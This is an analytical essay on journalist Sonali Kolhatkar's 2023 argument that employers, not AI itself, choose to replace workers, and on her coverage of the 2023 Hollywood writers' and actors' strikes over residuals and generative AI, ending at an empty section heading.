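# Sonali Kolhatkar on AI, automation and workers, including the 2023 Hollywood strikes

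## Sonali Kolhatkar and the dispute in Hollywood

Sonali Kolhatkar is an American journalist who writes about race, work and the economy for progressive outlets and hosts *Rising Up With Sonali*, a weekly television and radio programme. In 2023 she argued that when people lose their jobs to AI, the cause is an employer's decision to replace them. She also covered that summer's Hollywood strikes, in which the writers' and actors' unions fought the major studios over pay and generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video after training on large amounts of existing work).

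Kolhatkar worked in science before she became a journalist. She has undergraduate degrees in physics and astronomy from the University of Texas at Austin and a master's in astronomy from the University of Hawaii. According to the website of her programme, *Rising Up With Sonali*, she then wrote software for a NASA space telescope at Caltech. Her first show was *Uprising*, a drive-time programme on KPFK, the Pacifica radio network's Los Angeles station. *Rising Up With Sonali* grew out of it and now airs on Free Speech TV and dozens of radio stations. Subscribers fund the show, and Kolhatkar alone books the guests, runs the live engineering and does the editing.

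Kolhatkar joined YES! Magazine, a solutions-minded publication, in summer 2021, according to its *Sonali Kolhatkar* page. She became a senior editor covering race, economy and democracy, and stayed until the magazine closed. During that time she also wrote a weekly column for Economy for All, where she is still a correspondent. Truthout's *Sonali Kolhatkar* page lists her as a monthly contributor there and a monthly columnist at OtherWords, a project of the Institute for Policy Studies. In These Times and The Nation have also published her work. In her columns, which are commentary, she openly sides with workers and takes much of her factual material from other outlets' reporting.

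### One column, several dates

*Economy for All* belongs to the Independent Media Institute, a nonprofit that supplies articles to partner publications. On the project's publisher portal, each article has a date under the words "Released for Syndication". Other editors then publish it, sometimes days later or under their own headline.

CounterPunch ran Kolhatkar's July 2023 column on the actors' walkout, and Radio Free reposted it on 17 July as *Hollywood Executives Bring Industry to Halt Rather Than Pay Workers a Fair Price* (2023). In Canada, Socialist Project (2023) changed "Price" to "Wage" in the title, added subheadings and replaced "nationwide" with "country-wide" in describing the strike. Black Commentator (2023) also published the column. Its opening introduces a broadcast interview with Piper French on a page of Rising Up With Sonali (2023).

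An earlier column on AI and employment was also reposted, appearing on ZNetwork and, in India, in Janata Weekly as *Replacing the Capitalist Dream of AI-Driven Profits*. A search for Kolhatkar on AI therefore returns multiple copies of the same columns, and a page's date may be when the column was reposted.

### Two strikes at once

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of film and television writers, began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023. *Generative AI and Hollywood Can Co-Exist* (Engler and Dhamani, 2023) puts the union's membership at about 11,500 screenwriters. The WGA was negotiating with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies, including Disney, Netflix, Amazon and Warner Bros. Discovery.

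The actors followed in July. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, also represents radio performers. Poynter (2023) reported that about 160,000 television and film actors were preparing to walk out. In June, nearly 98% of those voting had authorised a strike. The contract expired at midnight on 12 July, the union's board called the strike the next day, and it began on 14 July. It lasted 118 days, according to The Nation's *The Settled Actors' Strike Brings Hollywood Back Online*.

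Before 2023, writers and actors had last been on strike together in 1960. According to SAG-AFTRA's magazine, the actors' strike that year won them pension and health benefits, and payments when their feature films aired on television.

A more recent precedent, the writers' 100-day strike of 2007 and 2008, mattered to them just as much. It was partly over "new media", which then meant little more than video on the internet. Alex Press, a labour reporter at the magazine Jacobin, told WNYC Studios' programme *The Takeaway* that the union held out to have such work covered by its contract. Fifteen years later that work had become streaming, which dominated the industry. The writers concluded that a union should settle the terms for a technology before anyone knows what it will be worth.

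At the start of the 2023 talks, Engler and Dhamani report, the studios called generative AI too new to write into a contract and wanted to postpone the subject for three years, the full length of the next agreement. This position had some merit. Dalton (2023), in *Writers strike*, an Associated Press explainer, thought it very unlikely that AI would widely displace writers or actors within three years, but added that concessions made in one contract are hard to reverse in the next. Waiting would also have weakened the unions' bargaining power if software could do part of a writer's job by 2026, because that power depends on how costly their members are to replace.

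### Residuals and streaming

Most of the money in dispute concerned issues older than AI, above all residuals, though AI drew headlines. Residuals are payments to writers and actors when their past work is shown again. They support people between jobs, and the gaps can last for years.

Broadcast television repeats popular shows, and the repeats bring further payments. A streaming service keeps a show in its catalogue instead. Writers received a fixed streaming residual, part of which could vary with the size of the service, but it did not rise with the number of people who watched the programme. A hit therefore earned its writer no more than a comparable flop on the same service. The companies also kept their viewing figures private, which made it hard to show what a programme had been worth.

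SAG-AFTRA said that the average residual payment under its film and television contracts was $225 in 2022, worth much less after inflation than the 2018 average. By contrast, AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), the studios' statement of 4 May, said that the writer of a one-hour episode for Netflix or Amazon received $72,000 in residuals over three years, $99,000 over five and $114,000 over seven. It also cited a 46% rise in streaming residuals that the writers had won in 2020 and had only recently begun to see.

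The figures are compatible because one is the average single payment to an actor, while the other is a writer's total over several years for one expensive hour of television. By the studios' own numbers, the writer's payments also fall quickly, from about $24,000 a year for the first three years to $13,500 a year for the next two and $7,500 a year for the two after that.

The writers asked for an additional residual based on viewership and for disclosure of the viewing figures. According to the chart that the WGA (2023) published as talks collapsed, the AMPTP rejected this and made no counter-offer. The two sides did negotiate over foreign streaming. The guild wanted services with more than 75 million foreign subscribers to pay $20,018 for the first year of a one-hour episode, and the studios offered $8,007 for any service above 45 million. The AMPTP objected that the guild's formula treated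 foreign subscribers like American ones, though many foreign subscribers pay far less.

The guild estimated that its demands would cost $429 million a year and the studios' offer $86 million. The AMPTP disputed the guild's figures, valuing its proposed rise in minimum pay alone at $97 million, where the guild had counted $41 million. By late August the WGA (2023) was telling members that its demands would cost Disney $72 million a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of the company's revenue. The cost looks smaller against revenue than it would against profit, but the comparison still makes it hard to believe that Disney could not afford the deal.

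The two sides also disagreed about staffing. The guild wanted at least six writers on a show's staff even before a studio had committed to making the series. The AMPTP called this a "hiring quota" that would force companies to employ writers they might not need.

The actors went further than the writers on streaming by asking for a share of the revenue. The studios refused, and the issue was still unresolved on 11 October, when the AMPTP (2023) suspended talks, saying that the latest version of the union's proposal, a bonus linked to viewership, would cost more than $800 million a year.

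### What the writers wanted on AI

The guild stated its AI demand in a few lines of its May chart: on any project under its contract, AI could not write or rewrite "literary material" or serve as "source material", and nobody could use members' work to train AI.

Both quoted phrases are contract terms that affect writers' pay. Literary material means scripts and other story forms a screenwriter produces. Source material means a novel, video game or other existing work that a writer turns into a script. As Dalton explained, credits are essential to writers' pay and prestige, and the guild did not want machine-made text to affect those credits. Without such a rule, a studio could generate a rough story, hand it to a writer and treat the job as a rewrite or an adaptation instead of an original script.

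This would have come close to a ban on AI for the studios, but it was looser for writers. "We're not totally against AI," Michael Winship, president of the guild's eastern branch, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2023), and Dalton reported that the guild would accept AI as a tool for writers to use in their own work. The dispute was largely over who would decide when to use it.

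The AMPTP rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. Press thought this offer "amounts to nothing". In a fuller statement on 4 May, the studios said that AI raised hard creative and legal questions for everyone and needed much more discussion. They said writers wanted to use the software without any change to how credits are decided, which was complicated because AI material can't be copyrighted. They added that the existing contract already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" from the definition of a writer, so software could not receive a writing credit.

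That last point is a fair answer to the fear of sharing credit with a machine, but much less so to the fear of losing work. A studio could deny software credit and still use it for a first draft, then hire fewer writers or hire them for fewer weeks. Dalton also pointed out that if a person and a program wrote something together, the studios' rule might leave nobody with the credit.

On 11 August, after more than three months of strike, the studios gave the guild a new package. The AMPTP (2023) published details of it on 22 August, advertising "unprecedented terms" on generative AI. The package included a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI produced part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The guild called the offer "neither nothing, nor nearly enough". It also accused the companies of going public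 to turn members against their negotiators, and complained of "limitations and loopholes and omissions", LAist reported.

### The argument over scanning actors

The threat to actors was more personal because generative AI could imitate individual actors. SAG-AFTRA asked for informed consent and fair pay whenever a company made a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice. It wanted the same protections when a company used AI to change a performance substantially.

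On 13 July, as the union called its strike, the AMPTP (2023) said it had offered a "groundbreaking AI proposal" to protect actors' likenesses. At a press conference, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the proposal would let studios scan background actors, or extras, and pay them for one day. He said studios could then use the scans in any project "for the rest of eternity", without the actors' consent or further payment.

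The studios denied the claim the same day. AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023) said the current proposal would let a company use a background actor's replica only in the film for which it had hired that actor. Any other use would require the actor's consent and a negotiated payment, subject to a minimum.

These accounts can't both describe the same offer. Crabtree-Ireland spoke of a day's pay, but SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), published four days later, said half a day's. In the chart attached to that statement, the union said only that the studios had "failed to address many vital concerns" and left performers vulnerable to replacement by replicas. The word "current" in the AMPTP's denial leaves open the possibility of an earlier, harsher draft. In another statement, the AMPTP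 (2023) complained that the union had left out proposals made verbally on 12 July, the last day of talks. The public statements don't settle the matter, but the offer may have changed in those final hours, with each side describing the version that suited it.

The two sides were closer on principle than the public dispute suggested. By 18 July the studios were saying, in the *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), that using a performer's likeness to generate a new performance required both consent and compensation. The terms they listed required written consent before anyone made a replica, and fresh consent and payment for later uses. The rule on later uses was the same for extras and principal actors.

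Two practical concerns remained. One was that a studio might scan an extra once and use the copy in later scenes of the same film. The AMPTP replied that existing rules already required producers to hire union extras up to a set number each day. Those rules protected the required jobs but not any beyond that number. The other concern was SAG-AFTRA's accusation that the studios wanted to train new AI systems on actors' performances without consent or pay. The AMPTP's list of protections did not mention training.

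## The argument that employers choose to replace workers with AI

The writers' guild wanted a say in when studios could use AI. In her column "Replacing the Capitalist Dream of AI-Driven Profits", Kolhatkar asked who should have that say in every other line of work. The earliest dated copy, on the Socialist Project website, is from June 2023. She quotes a warning that Mathias Döpfner, head of the German media group that owns Politico, gave his staff at the end of February 2023, so the column must date from between then and June, when OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was in its first year.

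Kolhatkar begins by noting that AI may produce ever more deceptive images, which can ruin lives or serve as propaganda, and that some people fear it will eventually cause human extinction. She calls these "valid worries" but says no more about them, and focuses on the "seemingly more mundane" threat to employment.

### A question with no employer in it

News sites were full of lists of the jobs most at risk from AI, and Kolhatkar found journalism on several of them. She suspects that editors write such headlines partly as clickbait for anxious readers, but her main complaint is that the framing hides the employer's role. The question "Will AI replace your job?" presents software as doing the replacing and leaves out the employer. This makes job losses look like "almost a natural phenomenon", as the ZNetwork copy puts it, when people in boardrooms are planning them.

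Kolhatkar's example is Döpfner, a chief executive who had warned that AI could improve independent journalism or replace it, and that only publishers with the best original content would survive. She calls this Darwinian logic. His framing is odd because he would be among those deciding which journalists to keep.

She is also unimpressed by the common defence of workers that machines will never match human creativity. She cares less about whether AI can replace people than about why "a small handful of humans" want it to. Her argument therefore depends less on the limits of the software than many arguments from 2023 did.

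Kolhatkar argues that AI is "simply a tool that can make life easier". Her examples of such tools are the machines that wash her clothes and dishes and the software graphic designers already paint with. She has no objection to AI that makes a job easier and gives people more leisure for the same pay or better, but she calls cutting salaries or eliminating jobs "a choice being made in a system that relies on profit motives". She then turns to that system and proposes public programmes that would help people directly, including a guaranteed basic income.

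Kolhatkar could have made more of her washing machine comparison. People who own a washing machine keep the time it saves them, but at work the employer usually owns the software and decides what happens to the saved time. Suppose an agency employs ten copywriters at $60,000 each, and new software halves the time their work takes. The agency could choose to send everyone home at midday on full pay, keep all ten working full days and try to sell twice as much copy, or keep only five and save $300,000 a year, less the cost of the software.

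Richard Wolff, a Marxist economist who wrote for the same institute, was blunter in "AI: Profit vs. Freedom", a column that Radio Free reposted on 25 September 2023. In the copy on ZNetwork, he calls it "simply false" to say that AI threatens millions of jobs, because, he argues, the threat comes from a system in which employers use technology to increase profit.

That goes too far. Without the software, the agency would have kept all ten copywriters, so both the technology and the decision were causes of the layoffs. Kolhatkar's own wording is more careful, at least where she writes that cuts "ought not to be inevitable".

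Her evidence on employers' motive is weaker. She says AI is booming because it brings corporations a windfall, and cites a forecast that the AI market would grow from nearly $100 billion to nearly $2 trillion by 2030. But a market forecast estimates what customers will spend on AI, not how much employers would gain by dismissing workers.

### Asking ChatGPT about capitalism

The oddest part of the column is an interview with ChatGPT. Kolhatkar asked whether a capitalist economic model puts human well-being at its centre. The reply was that capitalism "in its purest form" doesn't explicitly make well-being its primary objective, and that it rests on a "belief" that self-interest leads to general prosperity. Kolhatkar points to the word "belief" and likens faith in markets to religion. She then asked what could replace capitalism and ensure most people's prosperity, and received five options,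 including socialism and a "resource-based" economy. She concludes that "even AI knows that there are alternatives."

None of this is evidence about capitalism, because a chatbot composes its answers from patterns in what people have written, and those answers depend on how the question is worded. It will list replacements for capitalism if asked for them, and it will probably answer just as fluently if asked why market economies grew rich.

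Even if the first answer is true, it doesn't help Kolhatkar much, because few defenders of markets think companies aim at human well-being. They think competition makes companies serve it anyway, as a baker feeds the neighbourhood to earn a living. To answer them, she would need to show that competition fails to do this, which she can't do by quoting a sentence from ChatGPT.

She may have meant the exchange as a joke mocking the technology, and her argument about employers does not depend on it. But the website Globeistan used the exchange as a selling point when it ran part of the column, telling readers in a summary that ChatGPT had offered many alternatives to capitalism.

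### What if a competitor does it first?

If the copywriting agency sends its staff home at midday on full pay and a competitor keeps only five copywriters, the competitor can sell the same amount of copy for half the labour cost. The competitor can then cut its prices, and the agency's clients will start to leave. All ten of the agency's copywriters may lose their jobs. An executive who would prefer to share the gains may therefore have little choice.

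Kolhatkar makes part of this objection herself in her column. She blames a handful of people in boardrooms, but she also says that profit governs the system they work in. Who those people are matters less the more their decisions depend on profit.

Some socialists accept the whole argument. Reform and Revolution's *AI Replacement Theory* (2026) says that under capitalism "AI will always be used to lay off workers", and that employers will work the remaining staff harder. If this is always true, appealing to employers is a waste of time, and reforms that leave the profit motive in place may be too. Kolhatkar is less consistent, because she ends by suggesting that people replace capitalism, yet most of the programmes she lists could exist within it.

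The best reply is that societies choose the rules under which companies compete. In an interview with The Markup, the economist Joseph Stiglitz said that economic outcomes depend not only on the laws of economics but also on "the laws of man", which politics shapes. For example, an American factory owner who wanted to shorten the working week in the early 1930s had to worry about rivals who did not. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 made long weeks more expensive for much of industry at once by requiring extra pay for overtime. The Hollywood unions sought something similar, since a contract with the AMPTP would bind all the major studios.

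Stiglitz also said that the current rules had entrenched market power. A company with few serious competitors can afford to be generous for longer than a small agency can. Competition hardly prevented Disney from meeting the writers' demands, since the guild estimated that they would cost the company little.

Tax rules may push employers towards replacing workers. In a 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued that companies were putting too much effort into automation and too little into tools that would make workers more capable. One reason they gave was that the American tax system places a heavier burden on hiring people than on buying equipment or software. They proposed taxing the two more equally.

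This reply has limits. A national law doesn't bind foreign competitors, and written copy is easier to sell across borders than in-person services such as haircuts. Protecting workers can also give employers more reason to replace them. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Vectors for Workers*, writes that automation has historically arrived where labour was expensive and resistance to employers strong, though he allows for other factors. If so, a law or contract that raises pay but doesn't address automation could hasten the layoffs its supporters fear.

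So even when employers face competition, job losses from AI still result from human choices, though not only those of a few greedy people. Some executives are free to keep their workers, and Kolhatkar is right to blame them when they don't. Where competition leaves an employer no alternative, the choice belongs to legislators and voters.

The view that the outcome is open is not limited to socialists. In *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist who has written a book on the future of work, discussed why people still control how automation will shape their lives.

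### Who gains, and when

A defender of automation can accept Kolhatkar's argument so far and still ask why anyone should want to stop automation. Employers have been replacing workers with machines for more than two centuries, mostly for profit, and people in industrial countries live far better than their ancestors did. Cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, and new kinds of work appear. Manufacturers made Kolhatkar's washing machine because they expected to profit from it.

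This objection is serious, and Kolhatkar doesn't answer it by calling the idea that capitalism helps everyone prosper a "great lie". A better reply is that the gains can come too late for the workers who are displaced. Most economists think an industrial revolution comparable to the first is under way, the journalist John Cassidy told The Nation (2026), and the first one displaced generations of skilled artisans in the north of England. A weaver who lost his trade in 1810 could have died before the average worker was much better off. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%, the economic historian Robert Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009).

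Both sides can therefore be right, because automation can make a country richer over a century and still ruin many of the people who live through its first decades. The machines don't determine how long that hardship lasts or who suffers it, and Kolhatkar's argument is most persuasive on this point. But her complaint is then about how a society divides the gains from automation, so it depends on those gains being real.

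### Layoffs before the software was ready

In 2023 this was largely speculation, but there is now some evidence on how employers behave. The timing of layoffs is a useful test. If technology were forcing employers to cut jobs, one would expect software to take over the work before the layoffs. When the layoffs come first, management is betting that software will be able to do the work.

In January 2026, Harvard Business Review published "Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance", an article based on a December 2025 survey of executives. The title alone is close to Kolhatkar's thesis, because an employer who lays off workers for what AI might do later can't claim that AI has already made them redundant.

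The same survey also complicates her argument. *Out of Office* (Rashkovan, 2026) reports that 90% of the executives said their organisations were getting moderate or great value from AI. People who have spent heavily on software have reason to say so, but the answer suggests that most of them were not simply betting on something useless. Some early layoffs may be defensive, made by companies that expect rivals to cut costs soon. Others may have little to do with AI, which companies may cite because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. The employer still decides in all these cases, as Kolhatkar argues, but a headline blaming AI for the last kind of layoff is also wrong because AI was not the main cause.

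Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. The count could be too high if companies use AI as an excuse, or too low if they prefer not to mention it. To get better information, New York became the first state to add a checkbox about AI to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs, in March 2025, but it still relies on employers being willing to tick the box.

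Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. This weakens Kolhatkar's 2023 opening, because the lists of threatened jobs she mocked there had named graphic designers, copywriters, customer service agents and telemarketers, and turned out to be a decent guide. The lists were useful to a graphic designer even if employers had a choice, since one can predict which jobs employers will cut without believing that they have to cut them.

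Layoff counts also miss people whom employers never hire, because a company that stops recruiting juniors has no layoffs to report. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, cites payroll data, examined by Stanford economists, showing that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year. The data don't show managers' reasons, and young workers suffer in any hiring slowdown. Still, a fall of that size in the most exposed fields is stronger evidence of harm than the layoff total.

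The threat of replacement can affect pay even when nobody loses a job, an effect that layoff counts don't measure. "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class," the sociologist Alex Hanna told Hayes (2026) in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, a Truthout podcast. An employee who thinks a program could do the job is less likely to ask for a raise, and may not find out whether the threat was real.

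Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, is 319,000 jobs above its trend. That is more than all the layoffs companies have blamed on AI. But few laid-off designers will become electricians, and much of the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. Total employment can look healthy while some workers do badly, much as happened in the north of England.

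### Beyond "a smarter Google"

Kolhatkar described ChatGPT in 2023 as "basically a smarter Google". That description doesn't fit the best AI systems of late 2026, which work for long stretches without supervision and can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Her argument has to hold for these systems and for stronger ones.

Part of Kolhatkar's argument still applies however capable AI becomes. A manager still has to decide to buy the software and end someone's employment, and Kolhatkar never relied on AI being bad at the work.

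Keeping workers becomes more expensive, relative to replacing them, as software does more of the job. In the copywriting example, the software halved the time a job took, and an agency that kept all its staff paid twice as much for labour as its leanest rival. If software could do nearly the whole job for a few hundred dollars a year, that agency would be paying $600,000 for work its rivals got almost free. Only a very protected business could do that for long. There would still be a choice about whether to replace workers, but it would rest almost entirely with governments instead of companies.

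Workers would also lose bargaining power. The good outcome Kolhatkar describes, more leisure at the same pay, depends on workers being able to insist on it, and they would have to do so when employers needed them least.

People disagree about how close that moment is. In *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, Newport collects some of the boldest forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that AI will automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Newport adds that some industry leaders have since backed away from such predictions. Kolhatkar's suspicion of forecasts is useful here because these come from people who sell AI, although that doesn't make them false.

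Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold of ability. In a 2026 essay that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, they cite software engineering, where mass layoffs hadn't happened even though few regulations protect programmers' jobs and AI is unusually good at the work. They expect most other professions to have more protection. If they are right, Kolhatkar is correct that capability alone doesn't determine what happens to jobs, but the danger is less urgent than she implies. However, their evidence is about the recent past, and AI systems keep improving. It is also hard to reconcile with the fall in employment among young people.

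Kolhatkar's claim that AI is "simply a tool" is the one most likely to fail as AI gets stronger. A tool such as a washing machine has no plans and poses no threat to humanity. Yet Kolhatkar had already called the fear of extinction valid, and that fear is largely about systems that people fail to control. She didn't say how this fits with calling AI a tool. If that fear came true, executives would no longer make the decisions. If AI stays under its owners' control, her question about who owns it becomes more important as AI improves.

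### Kolhatkar's later work

No later column has been found in which Kolhatkar changes her mind about AI and jobs or returns to the subject at length. The magazine In These Times lists 19 of her pieces, on subjects from child poverty to immigration enforcement funding, and none has a title about AI. One, like the column, discusses employers' motives, in this case for breaking labour laws and fighting unions. The magazine's December 2026 article on AI layoffs, *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, was by Conor Lynch.

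Her recent books are also about other subjects. *Talking About Abolition* (2025) argues for a society without police, and *Breaking ICE* (2026), according to her biography at the Independent Media Institute, is about how communities defend themselves against immigration enforcement. She may well have discussed AI on her weekly programme, where remarks are harder to trace than in print. The closest thing to a follow-up in her published work came in the summer of 2023, when Hollywood's actors joined the writers on strike.

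## Kolhatkar's coverage of the writers' and actors' strikes

Kolhatkar first wrote about the dispute in late April 2023, before anyone had walked out, and her column did not mention AI. Nearly 80% of the writers' guild had just voted, and nearly 98% of those voters had authorised a strike. In Socialist Project's *TV Writers Flex Their Union Power*, she blames the streaming services, which negotiated very low residuals when they were minor players and kept paying those low rates after they came to dominate television. She adds that some were removing shows to get a tax write-off and avoid paying the people who had made them.

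Kolhatkar didn't believe companies that said they were short of money, since they had found the money to buy one another. Amazon had acquired MGM for $8.5 billion, and Warner Bros. had merged with Discovery in a $43 billion deal. These deals are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies often pay for mergers with shares or borrowed money, and the debt can leave them with less to spend on wages.

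AI was already an issue in the talks by 17 April, when Fortune (2023), citing Variety, listed it after pay and writers' freedom to take other work between jobs.

About three weeks into the strike, Kolhatkar interviewed Annie Stamell, a television writer. The video is for subscribers, but its public description on Rising Up With Sonali lists streaming residuals "among other things" as what was at stake. It also describes students and picketing writers booing David Zaslav, head of Warner Bros. Discovery, throughout his commencement speech at Boston University.

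That July, Stamell said in People's *Hollywood on Strike* that the strike hadn't changed much for her financially because she already needed side jobs to support her full-time one. One of them was copywriting for an advertising agency, work which Kolhatkar included among the threatened occupations in her column on AI, so a writer in Stamell's position could lose the side job as well as the main one.

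Kolhatkar's AI column doesn't mention the writers' strike. When the column appeared on the Socialist Project website in June, the writers had been on strike for at least a month, partly over who would decide when studios could use AI. Their strike was a clear example of workers contesting the choice she described.

### The July column

Kolhatkar's interview with the journalist Piper French, also for subscribers, came as the actors walked out. Its description on Rising Up With Sonali mentions both AI and streaming residuals, but the column she published that week doesn't mention AI. The omission is odd because days earlier the actors' chief negotiator had publicly accused the studios over the scanning of extras, one of the clearest cases that summer of employers wanting to replace people.

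Kolhatkar's coverage of the strikes focused on inequality. In Socialist Project's *Hollywood Executives Bring Industry to Halt* (2023), she contrasts the actor Kendrick Sampson, who had opened 50 residual cheques worth $86 in total, with Disney's head, Bob Iger. Iger was making $27 million a year, had recently spent $7 million renovating a mansion, and was telling the actors to "be realistic".

Sampson's cheques averaged $1.72, far below the $225 that the actors' union gave as the average payment in 2022, so they show how small residuals can get, not what most payments were. The comparison with Iger supports the writers' case better than the actors'. Kolhatkar remarks that Iger could afford to work for free. His salary would have covered more than a third of what the writers' guild estimated its demands would cost Disney each year, but shared among 160,000 actors it comes to about $169 each.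 High executive pay gives workers a fair reason to distrust a company that pleads hardship, but it doesn't show that the company can afford everything they ask for.

Kolhatkar also places the actors in a wave of strikes called #HotLaborSummer. Some 15,000 hotel workers had walked out in Los Angeles, and 340,000 workers at the delivery company UPS were threatening to. She notes that the UPS workers had more leverage, because a strike could have hurt the company within days, while the studios were saving money on halted productions and filling their schedules with unscripted and foreign shows. UPS settled before anyone walked out, but the Hollywood strikes went on for months.

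### Did the studios bargain in good faith?

In her most serious charge in the column, Kolhatkar states as fact that the AMPTP "failed to negotiate in good faith" with the writers. She relies mainly on a report in the trade publication Deadline, in which an anonymous studio executive said the plan was to let the strike drag on "until union members start losing their apartments and losing their houses". Another insider called this "a cruel but necessary evil".

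American labour law requires both sides to bargain in good faith, which means meeting at reasonable times and sincerely trying to reach an agreement, but neither has to make a concession. Kolhatkar cites no ruling that the studios broke this rule, and unions often accuse employers of bad faith. In January 2026, staff at the writers' guild's western branch accused their managers of "bad faith surface bargaining", according to Davies in the Los Angeles Times.

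Much can be said for the studios' side. The Lead reported that they had offered rises in minimum pay of 9% to the writers, who wanted 16%, and 12.5% to the actors, who wanted 19%. They reached a deal with the directors' guild in early June, though LMU Magazine notes that directors have historically stayed close to the studios. In April, the AMPTP complained to Fortune (2023) that the writers' guild had announced its strike vote "before the parties even exchanged proposals".

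The silence after the talks failed looks worse. The two sides went months without meeting, each blaming the other, according to Jay Kuo's newsletter statuskuo, which holds the studios responsible. In The New Republic's *Hollywood CEOs Thought They Could Wait Out a Writers’ Strike*, a striking writer complained that executives later berated the guild's negotiators and tried to bypass them by leaking offers to members. Both accounts are partisan, but the studios did publish their August offer while talks were continuing.

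This amounts to hard bargaining, and some of it was ugly. Making a strike expensive for strikers isn't in itself bad faith, any more than striking is bad faith because it costs the employer money. If the executive quoted in Deadline was describing an agreed policy of stalling no matter what the union offered, Kolhatkar was right to charge the studios with bad faith. But one anonymous remark can't establish that, and she should have presented the charge as the writers' view.

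### On the picket line at Disney

Kolhatkar spent the morning of 26 July with strikers outside Disney's headquarters in Burbank and made a 26-minute programme from it, Rising Up With Sonali's *Why Hollywood’s Rank and File Are Striking*. According to the programme's description, she asked them why their unions were striking and how workers were struggling "even as corporate studios are thriving". The description treats it as fact that the studios were thriving, which the studios disputed.

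Within days, Kolhatkar published an essay in YES! Magazine, *From Picket Lines to Plot Lines*, in which she ranks the issues for the first time. She calls residuals "an urgent matter of financial sustainability" for people between projects. She calls AI "an existential matter" because robot-generated scripts could replace writers and digital replicas could replace actors. She writes almost nothing else about AI, apart from quoting the actor Adina Porter, who told her, "I never thought I'd have to say this, but I'm an actual human being."

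Kolhatkar gives more space to race. Marita de Lara, another actor on the picket line, thought it "no accident" that pay was under attack just as television was opening up to people of colour. Kolhatkar calls this "a strong accusation" but doesn't investigate it, and her own April column points to a more ordinary explanation, that the low residuals dated from when streaming was small. That column also makes a better argument about race, because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Networks were cancelling shows to save money, and John Landgraf, the chairman of FX, feared the effect on the representation of racially diverse communities.

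Everyone she quotes from the picket line is a striker. Executives appear only through their public statements, which she or somebody on Twitter usually mocks. YES! labels the essay as opinion, so it need not be neutral, but Kolhatkar doesn't say whether she asked the studios for comment. When NPR interviewed the guild's chief negotiator that September, in WUSF's *Chief WGA negotiator weighs in on tentative union deal* (2023), the host told listeners that the programme had also asked the studios for an interview.

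The most serious omission in Kolhatkar's coverage is the people who were neither strikers nor executives. Camera operators, drivers and caterers also lost work, though they had no vote on the strike and no prospect of a better contract from it. In April Kolhatkar had warned that a long strike would put others out of work, and noted that the previous one had cost the Los Angeles economy more than $2 billion. But in July, when the AMPTP spoke of hardship for "countless thousands of people who depend on the industry", she called the statement heartless, though it was true as well as self-serving.

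Her readers also hear little of the disagreements among writers, who, as a media critic observed that May, were far from united about AI.

### Anger into scripts

Kolhatkar most wanted the strikes to lead to better television. She first raised the idea on 30 May in YES! Magazine's *Hollywood Finally Starts Skewering White Wealth* (2023), an essay on *Succession*, the HBO drama about a family of media billionaires. She argues that television shapes what people think is normal, and that for decades it had treated wealth as a pleasant backdrop. She thought writers who were fighting for their own pay might start exposing the people who control the economy.

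By late July, Kolhatkar was talking to the strikers, who were picketing alongside hotel workers from the union UNITE HERE. She hoped they were collecting material on how ordinary Americans get by. Alex Manugian, a writer and actor, agreed with her that future scripts should criticise American capitalism. "The trick is to do it in a way that's still, hopefully, super entertaining," he told her.

Writing an entertaining script may be easier than getting it made, since writers don't decide what studios produce. Kolhatkar's model is *I'm a Virgo*, an anti-capitalist series by the film-maker Boots Riley, which shows that such work can reach an audience. But Riley made it for Amazon, one of the companies the writers were striking against, and studios can sell anti-capitalist stories as readily as any others.

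Some critics doubt that these shows change anything. The Guardian's *TV’s Succession doesn’t skewer the 1%* (March 2023) complained that they promise to upend the status quo "but leave it safer than ever". Kolhatkar cites research from the London School of Economics linking programmes that glamorise wealth to support for welfare cuts, though this doesn't show that satire has the opposite effect. There is also little sign that the strikes changed what Hollywood makes. More recently, The American Scholar's *Gilded Guilt* still objected to series that ask viewers to sympathise with the very rich, such as Netflix's *House of Guinness*.

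No column or broadcast by Kolhatkar on the settlements has been found, so her known coverage ends before the outcome. That autumn she turned to the car workers' strike. Ford said electric cars take 40% less labour to build, and Kolhatkar proposed that workers take the saving as shorter hours without losing pay. This applies her argument about AI and leisure more directly than anything she wrote about Hollywood. It would also be expensive, because if hours fell by the full 40%, hourly pay would have to rise by two-thirds to keep earnings level. The union was asking for a 46% rise.

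### How much of the dispute was about AI

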